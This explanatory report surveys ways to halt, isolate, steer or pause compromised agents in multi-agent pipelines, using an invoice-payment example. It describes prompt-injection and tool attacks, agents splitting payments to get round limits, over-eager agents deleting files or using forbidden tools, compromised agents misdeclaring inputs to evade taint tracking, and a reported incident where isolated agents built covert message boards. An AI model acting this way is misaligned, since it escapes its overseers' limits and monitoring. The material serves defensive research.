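AG2, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, fills the gap left by blocked text with a notice. According to AG2's *Safeguards*, developers write a policy file in which each rule covers one sender and one receiver, so a pair without a rule has no check. Each rule specifies a check, which can use a text pattern or a language model, and an action. The action can be "block", which replaces the whole content with a notice, "mask", which removes only the sensitive parts, or a warning. Masking can preserve useful work that blocking would lose.

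Replacing a flagged message with a notice doesn't end the run. In AG2's example, a hospital system drafts text messages to patients, and a tool adds an instruction to extract patient data. The guard replaces both drafts with a notice, so neither patient gets a reminder. The planner has standing instructions to output "TERMINATE" if it detects a violation, and the run stops when that word appears. Stopping therefore depends on a language model detecting the violation and following its instructions. It's unclear from the published logs whether this works, because the planner also outputs "TERMINATE" in the run without safeguards. A developer who wants a violation to end the run should put that decision in code.

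### Cutting off a flagged agent

Blocking one message is not enough if the agent will keep producing bad ones, for example because an attacker has changed its instructions or memory. In that case, the guard can isolate the agent. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems in which agents exchange messages over several rounds.

At the end of each round, G-Safeguard represents the system as a graph, with agents as points and their messages as links. A graph neural network, a model that learns from such structures, estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. It uses what the agent wrote and what its neighbours sent it. The system then deletes the flagged agents' outgoing links for the next round:

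E(t+1) ← E(t+1) \ {(i, j) : agent i was flagged in round t}.

Here E(t+1) is the set of links in the next round, and (i, j) is a link that carries messages from agent i to agent j. A flagged agent can still receive messages, but no other agent reads what it writes. *BlindGuard* (2025) uses nearly the same response. Its text describes cutting links in both directions, but its formula removes only the outgoing ones.

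Isolating an agent stops more legitimate work than blocking a message. Cutting off the invoice reader would block the 39 good invoices along with the bad one, unless another agent could take over. Isolation makes sense when the agent itself is unreliable. It makes much less sense when one document was bad and the agent starts each new document with a clean context.

More seriously, the deletion applies only to future messages. Within a round, each agent runs after the agents whose output it reads. If the invoice pipeline worked this way, the reader, planner and payer would all run in the first round, and G-Safeguard would make its first assessment after the payment. Even if the payment came a round later, the planner would already have the false account number and could still send it to the payer unless the detector flagged the planner too. The detector can do that in principle, but a planner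 that passes on a plausible account number may not look suspicious.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time their system identifies an attacker, and their results fit this. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the share of agents giving malicious or wrong answers began at 29%. After three rounds it was 46% without the defence and 28% with it. Cutting links stopped the problem from spreading but left it close to its starting level, part of which was probably ordinary error. Isolation didn't help in a chain of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents facing tool attacks, where the share after three rounds was 21% without the defence and 29% with it.

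*INFA-Guard* compares a defence that deals only with the original attackers with one that also covers the agents they have infected. Attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence covered only the original attackers. An infected agent isn't under the attacker's direct control, so a guard that looks only for the source can miss it and let it pass the harm on. *PropGuard* (2026) therefore first reconstructs how the bad influence moved through agents, messages and memory, then tries to repair the damage.

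## Stopping everything the bad output has reached

When a flag comes late, stopping the agents that have read the bad output matters more than stopping the agent that produced it. In the invoice pipeline, the planner and the payer can send the false payment without further output from the reader, so supporters of selective containment would stop both. They would leave the notifier running because it has read nothing from the other three agents.

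This approach depends on a provenance record. The pipeline also has to trace the bad output and act on the result before the payment goes out.

### How damage spreads through reading

Database researchers worked on the same problem more than twenty years ago. In *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance*, Liu and Jajodia considered a database that accepts a malicious transaction and detects it only later. If a harmless transaction reads an item the malicious one wrote, everything the harmless transaction then writes is suspect, and any transaction that reads those writes can spread the damage further.

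In their example, a malicious transaction changes items x and u. A harmless transaction reads x and then writes x and y. Another reads u, y and z and then writes all three, so z is damaged although the attacker never touched it. One more transaction runs after the attack but reads only z, before the damage reaches it, so its work is sound. A transaction that runs after the attack is suspect only if it reads something damaged.

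Working out which items are damaged takes time, and new transactions can spread the damage while the analysis runs. Liu and Jajodia propose immediately blocking access to more items than necessary, then releasing the sound ones as the analysis clears them. This makes some good data temporarily unavailable but stops the damage from spreading. *Multiphase damage confinement system for databases* (Liu and Wang, 2003) describes a working system built on this idea. The same choice arises in agent pipelines, where restoring a backup often can't undo the effects.

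### How Airlock traces bad output

Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues tested in a smart home, applies this approach to agents on several machines. Each machine, or site, runs a trusted program that handles all of its agents' messages, tool calls and external actions. The agents themselves don't hold the credentials for devices or for the messaging system. A central coordinator collects the sites' logs and sends stop commands.

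Permissions narrow as work passes from a parent agent to a child:

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child's agent) ∩ Scope(parent).

Grant is what the administrator allows that agent to do in general, and Scope is what it may do in this task. If the administrator lets the payer send payments and emails, but the planner's own task permits only payments, the payer can send payments but not emails in this task. This limit reduces the number of agents that could cause any given effect, and therefore the number of places where the coordinator may have to intervene. It doesn't prevent the false payment, since the payer is allowed to pay.

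The provenance record comes from the sites' logs, which list in order what each agent read and wrote. The coordinator combines the logs into a graph whose arrows link an output to the task that used it, one turn of a conversation to the next, or a parent task to its child. Airlock ignores the parent-to-child arrows when tracing taint because they represent permission, not information.

A task or output v is tainted if it is one of the original sources, or if it used something tainted after the taint had arrived there:

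taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or some u → v has taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v).

X₀ is the set of original sources, t_taint(u) is the time when u became tainted, and t_use is the time when v used u. The planner reads the false account number at three seconds, so a reporting agent would be clean if it had read the planner's list at two seconds but tainted if it had read it at four.

### Reading bad output and acting on it

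The record shows what an agent read, but the agent may not have used all of it. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, Airlock treats them all as used. If the payer reads a batch of 40 payments with one false account number, the payer and all 40 payments are tainted. The notifier can continue, but the other 39 suppliers have to wait to be paid.

Tracing actual influence through a language model is much harder than tracing values through ordinary software. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, illustrate the difficulty with three cases:

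- A web page tells an agent to include a confidential patient note in a memo but to reword it, so no exact phrase from the note survives.
- A poisoned search result makes an agent send its research to an attacker's server. The result changes which tool the agent uses, although its text need not appear in what the agent sends.
- An agent stores a document in memory on one day and uses it in a report three days later, after the log of the first session has ended.

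Their system, NeuroTaint, compares the meaning of texts to detect rewording. To detect hidden influence, it replaces the suspect material with neutral content and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action. It scored 0.928 on a test set the researchers built themselves, where 1 means finding every flow with no false reports. But it works offline, from a complete log, so it can't stop a payment that is due in a second. It might be more useful afterwards, for deciding which of the 39 honest payments to release.

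Airlock's crude rule avoids these difficulties within the channels it records. It counts every reader as tainted, so it doesn't have to detect paraphrases or changed decisions. However, it also stops some work that the bad output never influenced.

If developers limit what each model reads, a flag can stop less work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels data by how far it can be trusted. Once untrusted data is in an agent's context, FIDES refuses consequential actions such as sending an email to an outside address. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places FIDES and NeuroTaint in a computer security tradition that goes back to the 1970s. FIDES was built for a single agent and doesn't wait for a flag, but one of its techniques would help here. It can store a tool's result in a variable and show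 the model only the variable's name. A planner that worked this way could arrange the batch without reading any account numbers. If the provenance record tracked each variable separately, the false number would then taint one payment instead of 40.

Another way to spare good work is to look for independent support. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the consequences of a faulty memory, then keeps any step that also rests on an unaffected source. If the planner cited the supplier register as well as the bad invoice, its entry for that supplier could stand. But one clean source is enough even if it supports only part of the step, so a register entry that confirmed the supplier's name could let through a payment with a false account number. For payments, the check would have to cover the account number itself. The researchers also warn that a missing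 link in the record lets contaminated work through, while a spurious link stops sound work.

### Quarantine or the cheapest cut

By default, Airlock responds with full quarantine. It pauses every tainted task, revokes the task's ability to send anything out, and holds all tainted outputs and pending effects. In the invoice pipeline, this stops the planner and the payer. Quarantine is simple because it needs no further calculation. It makes sense when nothing a tainted agent produces is worth having, but it also stops tainted agents from doing harmless work.

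The alternative is to leave tainted agents running and cut them off only from protected effects, which are the effects that the operator says tainted work must never cause. The coordinator draws a graph of the work now in progress, including messages that nobody has read yet and the next step that each task is permitted to take. It then looks for the cheapest set of switches that leaves no path from tainted work to a protected effect. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut:

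minimise Σ cost(a) over the chosen switches a, so that no path runs from tainted work to a protected effect.

Some switches temporarily pause a task, hold back what it sends, or hold a single message or scheduled effect. Others permanently revoke a task's permission, its access to one target, or a credential.

Each switch has a weight, which is an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. Tainted work counts as zero. A bad estimate can waste healthy work, but it doesn't make the cut less safe, because every set of switches the coordinator can choose closes all the paths. For example, Airlock estimates the loss from revoking a permission based on the healthy tasks running at that moment. Revoking an idle agent's permission therefore seems to stop almost no healthy work, even if the agent has an afternoon of work planned.

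In general, no known method for finding the least disruptive set of switches stays fast as the graph grows. Airlock usually avoids this problem because its switches nest inside one another. Pausing an agent blocks everything that holding its external actions would block, which includes everything that revoking its permission would block. For nested switches, a standard maximum-flow calculation finds the exact answer quickly. If several agents share one credential, the switches can overlap without nesting. Airlock then tries every combination of the switches that don't nest, up to 12 of them, or uses a slower general solver.

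This response depends heavily on which effects are chosen for protection. If the company protects payments but not messages to staff, the planner can still send a clerk the false account number, and the clerk can pay the invoice by hand. In the smart-home tests, the minimum cut protected the lamps, but the assistant kept giving users tainted answers.

### A payment due in 0.7 seconds

The cheapest switch is useless if it takes effect after the payment. Airlock therefore applies the deadline condition from the lamp example to each switch a and effect e separately:

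now + β + L(a) < d(e).

The planning allowance β is the same for every switch, but the control delay L(a) depends on the switch's site and the deadline d(e) depends on the effect. The same switch can therefore qualify as fast enough to stop a later effect but not an earlier one.

Suppose the payer has one payment left to submit, the one to the false account, and that payment will commit in 0.7 seconds. The company has three switches. Their costs and delays are illustrative, but the planning allowance of 0.05 seconds is Airlock's default.

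| Switch | Cost | Control delay | Delay plus allowance | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment at the bank gateway | 1 | 0.9 s | 0.95 s | No |
| Revoke the payer's permission to pay | 2 | 0.45 s | 0.50 s | Yes |
| Pause the payer | 5 | 0.45 s | 0.50 s | Yes |

A planner that ignored deadlines would choose the hold at the gateway, which would take effect a quarter of a second after the money was gone. Airlock chooses revocation because it costs less than the other switch that is fast enough. If the payment were due in two seconds, the hold would take effect in time and be the better choice.

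Revocation works only if the gateway checks the payer's permission again when it commits the payment. In this example, the gateway looks up the permission in a separate service, which receives the revocation sooner than the gateway can apply a hold. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how revocation can fail without the second check. Once a credential has authorised an operation, the operation may be ready to commit without consulting the credential again, so revoking the credential does not stop it. Airlock's own gateway rechecks permissions at commit and uses the same lock for effects and stop commands, so each effect falls clearly before or after the stop.

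The notifier keeps running because the false account number can't reach a payment through it. Pausing it would interrupt more work without blocking any route to a payment.

Revoking the payer's permission can also be cheaper than holding payments one by one. If all 40 payments in the tainted batch were still pending with plenty of time left, holding them individually would cost 40, while revoking the permission would still cost 2. After a revocation, though, the honest suppliers would have to wait until someone gave the payer a new permission.

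Deadlines sometimes make two overlapping switches necessary. Zhan and colleagues give an example with three effects. Revoking a parent's permission carries a penalty of 1 and would eventually block all three effects, but only the first and third in time. Revoking a child's permission carries a penalty of 10 and blocks the first and second in time. The safe choice with the lowest penalty is to revoke both, for a total of 11. A system that ignored the deadlines would revoke only the parent's permission and wrongly report the second effect as blocked.

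Revocation can also stop legitimate work if other agents share the payer. Suppose a payroll agent may use it as well. *VERA* (2026) proposes that withdrawing one delegation should stop only the agents whose every chain of authority depended on it:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where G is the graph of delegations, e is the one withdrawn, and reach means all the agents that still have authority from some legitimate root. The payer would lose its authority from the planner but keep its authority from payroll. In replayed workflows, this rule preserved all 320 shared agents that had another valid parent, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped them. Valid authority doesn't make data clean, however. If a payroll task has read the false account number, a taint-based system still has to contain it.

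### Why holds stay until every site confirms

Agents keep working while a stop command is on its way. The planner might pass the batch to a second payer at another site, and that site's log might not have reached the coordinator yet. Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with two services. One reports that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and the other reports that its incoming queue is empty just before it accepts the message. Both reports are true, but a live message is still in transit.

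Like the database researchers, Zhan and colleagues therefore hold more than necessary at first and release the surplus later.

1. The coordinator sends out the cheapest cut. It also labels all work on the tainted side, so that anything new from that work needs the coordinator's approval before it can proceed. If a deadline is very close, the coordinator temporarily holds everything leaving the tainted tasks as well.
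2. Each site applies its commands and replies with its current position in its log. The coordinator waits until it has read every site's log up to that position. It then works out again what is tainted and checks that the switches in force still separate it from every protected effect.
3. The coordinator recalculates the cheapest cut and lifts the temporary holds that it no longer needs. Before lifting each one, it checks that the remaining switches still close every path. Revocations stay in place.

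In the invoice example, the payment is due in less time than two rounds of control messages take, so Airlock would add the temporary holds to the revocation, pausing the planner and the payer. Both could resume after all the sites had confirmed, but the payer still couldn't pay.

The wait guards against a payment by the second payer. Suppose the coordinator lifts the hold on the batch because the first payer has lost its permission, but the second payer's site has not yet replied. The second payer may have read the false number a moment earlier without the coordinator's graph showing it, and could then send the payment. Once the coordinator has read that site's log, it can include the second payer in the cut.

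Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted effect commits at a protected target after the second step is complete. The proof doesn't cover the time between the flag and that moment, so a payment could still commit before the stop takes effect. If a site fails to reply, the coordinator treats the outcome as indeterminate and keeps the holds in place. This is safer, but one unreachable site can keep healthy work waiting indefinitely. Zhu and Wang also don't count a timeout as a successful stop.

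Their small test illustrates why the check at the point of commit matters. An already scheduled effect still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that only withdrew the underlying authority. Two runs that also placed a barrier at the point of commit rejected it. The test had few runs and used no real outside services, so it demonstrates the mechanism but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

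### What the guarantee depends on

The alert has to identify the true source. In the invoice example, the guard flags the reader's output, but the source is the invoice. Tracing forward from the output finds the planner and the payer but misses anything else the reader did with the invoice, such as saving the account number directly to a shared memory. The coordinator can trace backwards from a flagged output to its possible origins, but a single alert isn't enough to determine which of them is at fault. Treating all of them as sources would be safer but would stop more work.

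Automated diagnosis may not find the original error in a multi-agent run either. According to *DCFA* (2026), methods that rely on a language model's reasoning do worse on long traces. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that redundant log entries make it hard for language models to find the true cause. Both papers propose rival methods, which is an incentive to stress these weaknesses, but a company still shouldn't assume that the first suspected cause is the right one.

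Every effect also has to pass through the gateway. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the stop controls of several agent frameworks and found that enforcement at the tool boundary closed every gap it had measured, for effects that go through that boundary. A payer that can also log in to the bank's website can bypass it. The provenance record has to be just as complete, because the coordinator can't trace a message that no site logged. This is hardest when agents from different organisations work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an error can spread from another organisation's agent along a path the deploying organisation can't see. If a supplier's agent writes the invoice, the company's record starts only when the invoice reaches the company's inbox.

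Finally, Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may malfunction or act on corrupted data, but don't adapt to evade the controls or attack the enforcement itself. An injected instruction could break this assumption. For example, Airlock lets a task declare which inputs it used, so a compromised agent could leave the bad invoice off its list. A developer can prevent this by accepting declarations only from ordinary code and treating a language model as having used everything it received.

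Unrecorded channels are harder to close. Zhan and colleagues open their paper with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used their legitimate credentials to turn a shared software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another message board. A provenance record would have helped trace those messages only if someone had thought to register a software repository as a place where agents might communicate.

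## Correcting the agent or asking a person instead of halting

Some flags concern an agent that is doing the right task in the wrong way. Suppose the payer in the invoice pipeline has to pay a genuine supplier £12,000, but the company limits it to £10,000 per payment. It prepares two payments of £6,000 to get round the limit, and the guard flags them before either goes out. There is no attacker, and the supplier should get the money. Halting the run would delay payments to 39 other suppliers.

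The guard could instead refuse both payments and tell the payer to send the invoice to the finance manager. Or the pipeline could hold the payments until the manager approves or rejects them. Many designs combine these two approaches.

### The case for correction

Check Point, a security company, argues that a kill switch should be the last resort. According to ETN, a Finnish technology news site, Check Point considers over-eager agents a much more common problem than hijacked ones. An over-eager agent that meets an obstacle may use a forbidden tool, delete files or fetch data from a source it isn't allowed to use. Shutting it down also ends its useful work, such as a half-finished software migration. If a security system interrupts work too readily, users may look for ways around it.

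Check Point's alternative is "agentic steering". The guard compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. Without that offer, an over-eager agent may respond to a refusal by trying another forbidden route. If the guard tells the payer how to get a large invoice approved, the payer has less reason to look for a way around the limit.

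In Check Point's own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions did, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without any security. ETN reports these results without figures and notes that they come from a research environment, not a product test. The results compare steering with blocking single actions, not with halting the run.

Check Point has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the AI Defense Plane, a product for controlling agents while they run (Help Net Security, *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane*, 2026). It also supplies detectors for Amazon's agent service, whose policy component uses the results to allow or deny an action, according to IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention suggesting a safe alternative.

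### How a refusal gets back to the agent

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that handles an agent's tool calls and returns refusals to the agent's model. The program works in five steps.

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Ordinary code checks the proposal against a list of rules and returns one of three decisions: allow, prompt or deny. Bans on the most dangerous actions come first, so a looser rule further down can't override them.
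3. An allowed call runs. A call marked "prompt" runs only if the application, or a person using it, confirms it. A denied call doesn't run.
4. The model receives a result for every call, including the refused ones. After a refusal, the result tells the model not to attempt the same action by other means.
5. The model reads the result and chooses its next step, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Some model providers require a result for every tool call, so leaving out results for refused calls could break the conversation. An explicit result also makes the agent less likely to misread a gap, as in the earlier case where an auditor was told by email that blocked data were unavailable.

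The code enforces the refusal by never running the call, but the instruction not to try another way works only if the model follows it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents that checked file paths in one tool but not in another, so a write that the first tool refused could still go through the second. A developer can fix this by enforcing the rule at a point that every route passes through. In the invoice pipeline, that is the payment service, which can apply the £10,000 limit to the whole invoice whichever tool the payer uses.

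One of Jin and colleagues' examples needs a similar fix. A customer-support agent may send a reply automatically if its confidence is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that value as an argument, so a hijacked agent could report a high number. Code outside the agent should calculate the value or instead check a fact that the agent can't change, such as whether the reply promises a refund.

Jin and colleagues present a design and three worked cases, without measuring how often the agent accepts a refusal or finishes its task afterwards.

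Other toolkits give the guard more influence over the next attempt. Strands Agents' *Lesson 7* describes a handler that can let an action proceed, send the model feedback so it tries again, or pause for a person. In Oracle's *Safety, guardrails, and steering*, a second model can approve, reject or rewrite each tool call before it runs. *MirrorGuard* (2026) replaces an agent's unsafe written reasoning with a corrected version before the agent chooses its action.

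When the guard rewrites a call, the correction relies more on the guard and less on the agent. Oracle's second model reads the agent's standing instructions, the user's goal and the call's arguments. If those don't include the supplier register, the model can't detect a false account number or supply the right one. For payments, rejecting the call and sending it to someone with access to the register is safer than having a model rewrite it.

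### How much work correction saves

*AgentBouncer* (2026) gives an example from software development. An attacker supplied a tool that checked code changes, as advertised, but also tried to delete something. The AgentBouncer guard, which inspects system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), refused only the deletion, and the agent completed its task. A less selective guard refused 31 of 39 harmless tool calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one and couldn't finish the task.

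*Environment Steering* (2026) has the best published results for correction. Its system checks where data came from before an action commits, and returns corrective feedback if the action breaks a policy. Across four sets of safety tests, it reduced attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. Task success was up to 12.7% higher than without a defence, so in the best case the feedback helped agents do their work. On another benchmark, one model completed less work, which the researchers attribute to that model's high variability. They also warn that the tests rarely examine what happens inside a tool and often judge safety only from its inputs and outputs.

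Strands Agents reports that agents using its steering passed all 600 runs of a benchmark, compared with 82.5% for written instructions alone. The company was testing its own product, and the benchmark measured whether agents follow instructions, so it doesn't show what happens under attack. Strands Agents recommends a separate policy control as the hard limit when steering isn't enough.

Part of the benefit credited to correction may come from a more accurate guard. *CT0* (2026) compared guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed injection attacks.

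| Guard | Successful attacks (of 64) | Harmless tasks completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| System-1 | 4 | 13 |
| System-2 | 2 | 22 |

The System-1 guard made ten harmless tasks fail, and the System-2 guard only one. A company that loses a lot of work to refusals might therefore gain more by replacing the guard than by adding suggestions to its refusals. A fair comparison of steering with blocking would require the same guard, with the same flags, in both conditions.

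### Why a hijacked agent is different

If an outsider hijacks an agent, for example by feeding it malicious instructions, Check Point recommends halting it immediately and automatically instead of steering it. A person can't react as fast as a machine.

There is a good reason for this. A refusal leaves the attacker's instruction in the agent's context, and correction gives the agent another attempt. If the guard misses each harmful attempt with probability m, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

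1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a guard misses 5% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one past it. Halting at the first flag reduces that to 5%, because the attacker then succeeds only if the guard misses the first attempt. The 40% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. A fixed rule will refuse the same payment every time, while an agent that changes its request after each refusal may succeed more often than the figure suggests.

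A limit on refusals keeps some of the benefit of correction. If the run ends at the third refusal, the chance in this example is 14%. The feedback should name the safe alternative without saying which check the action failed, since a hijacked agent could use that information.

The harder problem is telling a hijacked agent from a mistaken one. A planner might try to pay an unknown account because it followed a hidden instruction or because it misread an invoice, and the guard might see the same tool call either way. Even if over-eagerness is more common, as Check Point claims, correcting every flagged agent could be a bad policy if one flag in a hundred involves a hijacking that costs the company £200,000.

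A provenance record can help the pipeline choose between correcting an agent and stopping it. If the flagged account number came from an outside document, the pipeline can treat the agent as possibly hijacked and stop it. If the agent has read only the company's own register and broken a spending limit, correction is a reasonable first response. This rule will sometimes halt an agent that merely copied a number wrongly, but that is less harmful than giving an attacker more attempts.

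Over-eager agents can also be dangerous without an outside attacker. ETN gives the July attack on Hugging Face as an example of over-eagerness. OpenAI's agents had already got round restrictions on internet access, so a polite refusal and a suggestion probably wouldn't have been enough. The choice between correcting an agent and halting the pipeline has to depend on the severity of the action as well as its cause.

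### Pausing a run until a person decides

Some decisions depend on facts or responsibilities that no agent has. The finance manager can phone a supplier to ask whether its bank details have changed, and can take responsibility for a large payment. People who favour human approval would therefore have the pipeline prepare such payments and leave the decision to the manager.

OpenAI's Agents SDK supports this with a setting on individual tools. Suppose the developer has marked the payment tool as needing approval.

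1. The payer's model calls the tool. The SDK records an interruption instead of making the payment.
2. The run pauses and returns a list of interruptions to the application, along with a saved state from which the run can continue.
3. The application shows the proposed payment to the manager, who approves or rejects it.
4. The application records the decision and resumes the same run from the saved state.

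If the manager is away until Monday, the application can store the state and resume the run then. The pause also works when the tool belongs to an agent further down the pipeline, whether control passed to that agent or another agent called it as a tool. The pause therefore covers the payer, even though the SDK's ordinary checks don't cover the transfers that lead to it.

OpenAI's sample code prints "Approval required" for each pending action, then approves it on the next line without asking anyone. A developer who uses the code to get human approval needs to replace that automatic approval with a reviewer's decision. The application also needs a rule for when nobody replies. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the action if the review times out, and the same rule suits payments.

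An approval should cover the exact action the person saw. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated an attack in which a tool changes after a user has approved it. When the approval was tied only to the tool's name, the attack caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions. When it was tied to a fingerprint of the tool's description, and the system rechecked that fingerprint at every call, the attack caused harm in none of 16. The manager's approval should likewise apply to one supplier, amount and account number. If the planner changes any of these while the run is paused, the pipeline should ask the manager again.

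In the same experiments, confirmation was among the defences with the least harm, but the researchers didn't test it against attacks adapted to get past it. With one model, GPT-5.6-luna, agents completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. With so few confirmed sessions, the difference could be chance. A simulated user gave the confirmations, so the results are weak evidence of how well a busy manager would choose.

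The reviewer also needs the right information. "Pay Northwind £4,800 to account 20481133" looks ordinary unless the screen shows that the register has a different account number. If the pipeline asks about all 40 payments every morning, the manager may start approving them without reading.

Rejecting a payment doesn't remove the false account number from the planner's context. After a rejection for suspected fraud, the pipeline should restart from the original invoices, without the suspect one, instead of continuing from the saved state.

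### When a person is too slow

In the invoice timeline, the guard raises its flag at 5 seconds and the payment commits at 8. A stop takes one second to come into force. If a person has to order it, the stop is in time only if

5 + h + 1 < 8,

where h is the time the person takes to notice the alert, understand it and act. That leaves less than two seconds. Hardly anyone could read the alert that quickly, let alone compare an account number with the register.

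The outcome depends on what the payment does in the meantime. Suppose the manager responds after ten minutes.

| Design | At 8 seconds | After ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The guard only sends an alert | The payment goes out | The manager stops the run, but the money has gone |
| The guard holds the flagged payment | The payment waits | The manager rejects it |
| Every payment needs approval | All 40 payments wait | The manager rejects one and approves 39 |

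Holding only the flagged payment delays legitimate work the least, but it depends on the guard noticing the problem. Requiring the manager to approve every payment gives them a chance to catch what the guard missed, but it delays everyone. A company could require approval only for payments above a certain amount or when a supplier's bank details have changed.

Unattended runs need different handling. In one of Jin and colleagues' cases, a scheduler starts a report at a fixed time, perhaps with nobody there to approve anything. The developer has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and the run fails visibly if it needs more than that.

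According to an opinion article in Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its own most severe monitoring alerts is that staff should pause the relevant activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. An unanswered alert therefore leads to a pause, which is the safer default. But 30 minutes would be far too long for a payment that commits in three seconds, so such a rule can only supplement an automatic hold.

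### Kill switches that an administrator triggers

Several companies sell switches that stop agents across an organisation. CrowdStrike, a US security company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. An authorised administrator can use it to stop a running agent, keep the agent from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. The product records each action for later review.

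CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, compared the switch to a car's airbags, which are worth having even when the car works as designed. The switch is also useful when the pipeline's own controls have failed, or when an agent isn't part of any pipeline the security team built. For example, an OpenAI approval can't help with a program that an employee installed without telling anyone.

At launch, though, the switch stopped agents only at a gateway, with termination on the machine itself planned for later, according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product as a way to quickly control access to AI models and a foundation for coordinated containment. An agent that loses access to its model can't choose new actions, but a payment it has already sent may still go through.

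Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected more broadly in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that "the hard part isn't stopping an agent" but knowing which one to stop in time and proving afterwards what it did. In the invoice pipeline, the alert identifies the reader, but the agent to stop is the payer, and an administrator can't know that without tracing the handoffs.

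Detection is also unreliable. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. These results don't give a failure rate for current products, because Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test and described it in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. They do show how often monitoring can miss an attack, leaving an administrator who has a working switch with no reason to press it.

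Some products remove the person from the decision. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that Trust3 AI's switch can fire automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold. This avoids the delay of waiting for a person to react, but makes the outcome depend on the score. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the manual button as a last resort for faults that get past the automatic responses, and says the button typically stops everything.

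Short-lived credentials are another backstop. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* so that agents don't keep running indefinitely. If the payer's credential expires after ten minutes, the payer loses its authority even if nobody notices a problem. The expiry wouldn't prevent the payment at 8 seconds, but it could prevent another one that afternoon.

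### Laws about shutting down models

Politicians also use the term "kill switch", usually for something much larger than stopping one pipeline. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to IT Brew, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". Neither bill creates a duty unless it becomes law.

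California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order in September 2026 that sets up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide. The Indian Express reports that the panel is to consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems. Gulf News adds that its recommendations are to cover independent checks of whether emergency shutoffs work. The order doesn't establish that a reliable kill switch exists.

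Shutting down the model would be a poor way to deal with one false invoice. It could interrupt every company that uses the model, including hospitals or banks with no connection to the problem. It might also fail to stop the pipeline if the pipeline uses the company's own copy of an open model, which the developer may not be able to shut down.

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance that is closer to what a pipeline operator needs. According to Gulf News's summary, stopping an agent's processes may not be enough, and emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. The guidance recommends giving each agent access only to the resources its task requires. In the invoice pipeline, the reader agent would be able to open invoices but not change bank details or make payments.

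Legislators also have to decide who may use such a switch. IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have that authority when a company's software includes AI. For a single pipeline, the company can decide this in advance. The guard could hold a payment automatically, the finance manager could release it, and a named person could stop the whole run if both fail.

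## What each kind of stop contains and what work it costs

Supporters of a full halt, a narrow block and selective containment disagree about how many harmful effects still happen after a flag and how much healthy work the stop interrupts. Zhan and colleagues measured both to evaluate Airlock. They ran the same workflows and faults on Airlock, LangGraph and A2A (Google's protocol for communication between agents), using each one's own stop controls. They didn't test correction or human approval.

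### How the comparison worked

The main tests used seven workflows, each with seven agents on three sites. Four workflows each had one planted problem: a wrong value that crosses from one team to another, an outdated setting that persists through a long conversation, a bad output with a single reader, or a faulty plan at the top. The other three were random workflows of 27 to 34 tasks. The agents were ordinary programs following fixed plans instead of language models, so every control faced the same fault.

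An alert then named the true source of the fault. Early alerts came a median of 0.93 seconds after the faulty output, and late alerts came after other agents had started reading it.

A run counted as clean if no tainted effect reached a protected target between the alert and the end of the run. Harm before the alert didn't count. The second measure was

kept work = C(finished without being redone) / C(at risk),

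where C is the amount of computation in the healthy tasks concerned. The researchers scored both measures from records at the destinations, not from Airlock's own logs.

Each combination of workflow and alert time had three runs, for a total of 42. LangGraph ran only three of the workflows, so it had 18 runs.

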